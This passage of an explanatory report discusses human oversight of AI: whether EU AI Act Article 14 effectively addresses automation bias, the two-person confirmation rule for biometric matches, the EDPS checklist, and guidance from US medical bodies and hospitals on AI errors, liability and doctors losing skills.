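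A firm could probably comply with Article 14 as worded without measuring any of the quantities described above. It could warn overseers about automation bias, train them, give them a way to override the system, and document all this. The article doesn't limit how many wrong outputs people may accept or require an unaided baseline. However, a regulator or court could decide that "effectively" requires evidence, and the European standards still in preparation could include tests.

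A duty to make people aware of automation bias is also a weak protection. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, people who had read a warning that the AI could mislead them still over-relied on it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. For example, the provider has to make overseers aware of the bias, but an employer may set their targets and workload.

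Article 14 is stricter about some uses of biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Both people still know which match the system proposed.

The EDPS checklist goes further. It also includes planted errors, tests without the system, and records of how often people detect errors. But the EDPS wrote it for EU institutions to assess themselves and says it isn't a formal test of compliance.

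### What hospitals and medical bodies advise

Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the American Medical Association's new brief divides responsibility for AI errors among physicians, developers and healthcare organisations, with separate duties for each. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality advises hospitals to make sure their safety monitoring can detect AI errors. It warns that existing monitoring may miss outputs that sound plausible but are clinically wrong, and suggests adding categories for AI to incident reports.

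*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that some hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, an American hospital group, reviews every AI tool before trainees use it, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026).

There is less agreement on which skills to protect. The physician Robert Wachter told the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) that the tool in the Polish study had become "something of a crutch", but added that losing a skill isn't always a problem. Many people, for example, no longer need to read maps. Tanner quotes Eric Poon of Duke Health asking which skills clinicians need to retain. The answer depends partly on where a hospital's AI fails, so the incident reports that AHRQ recommends could also help hospitals decide what doctors should practise.
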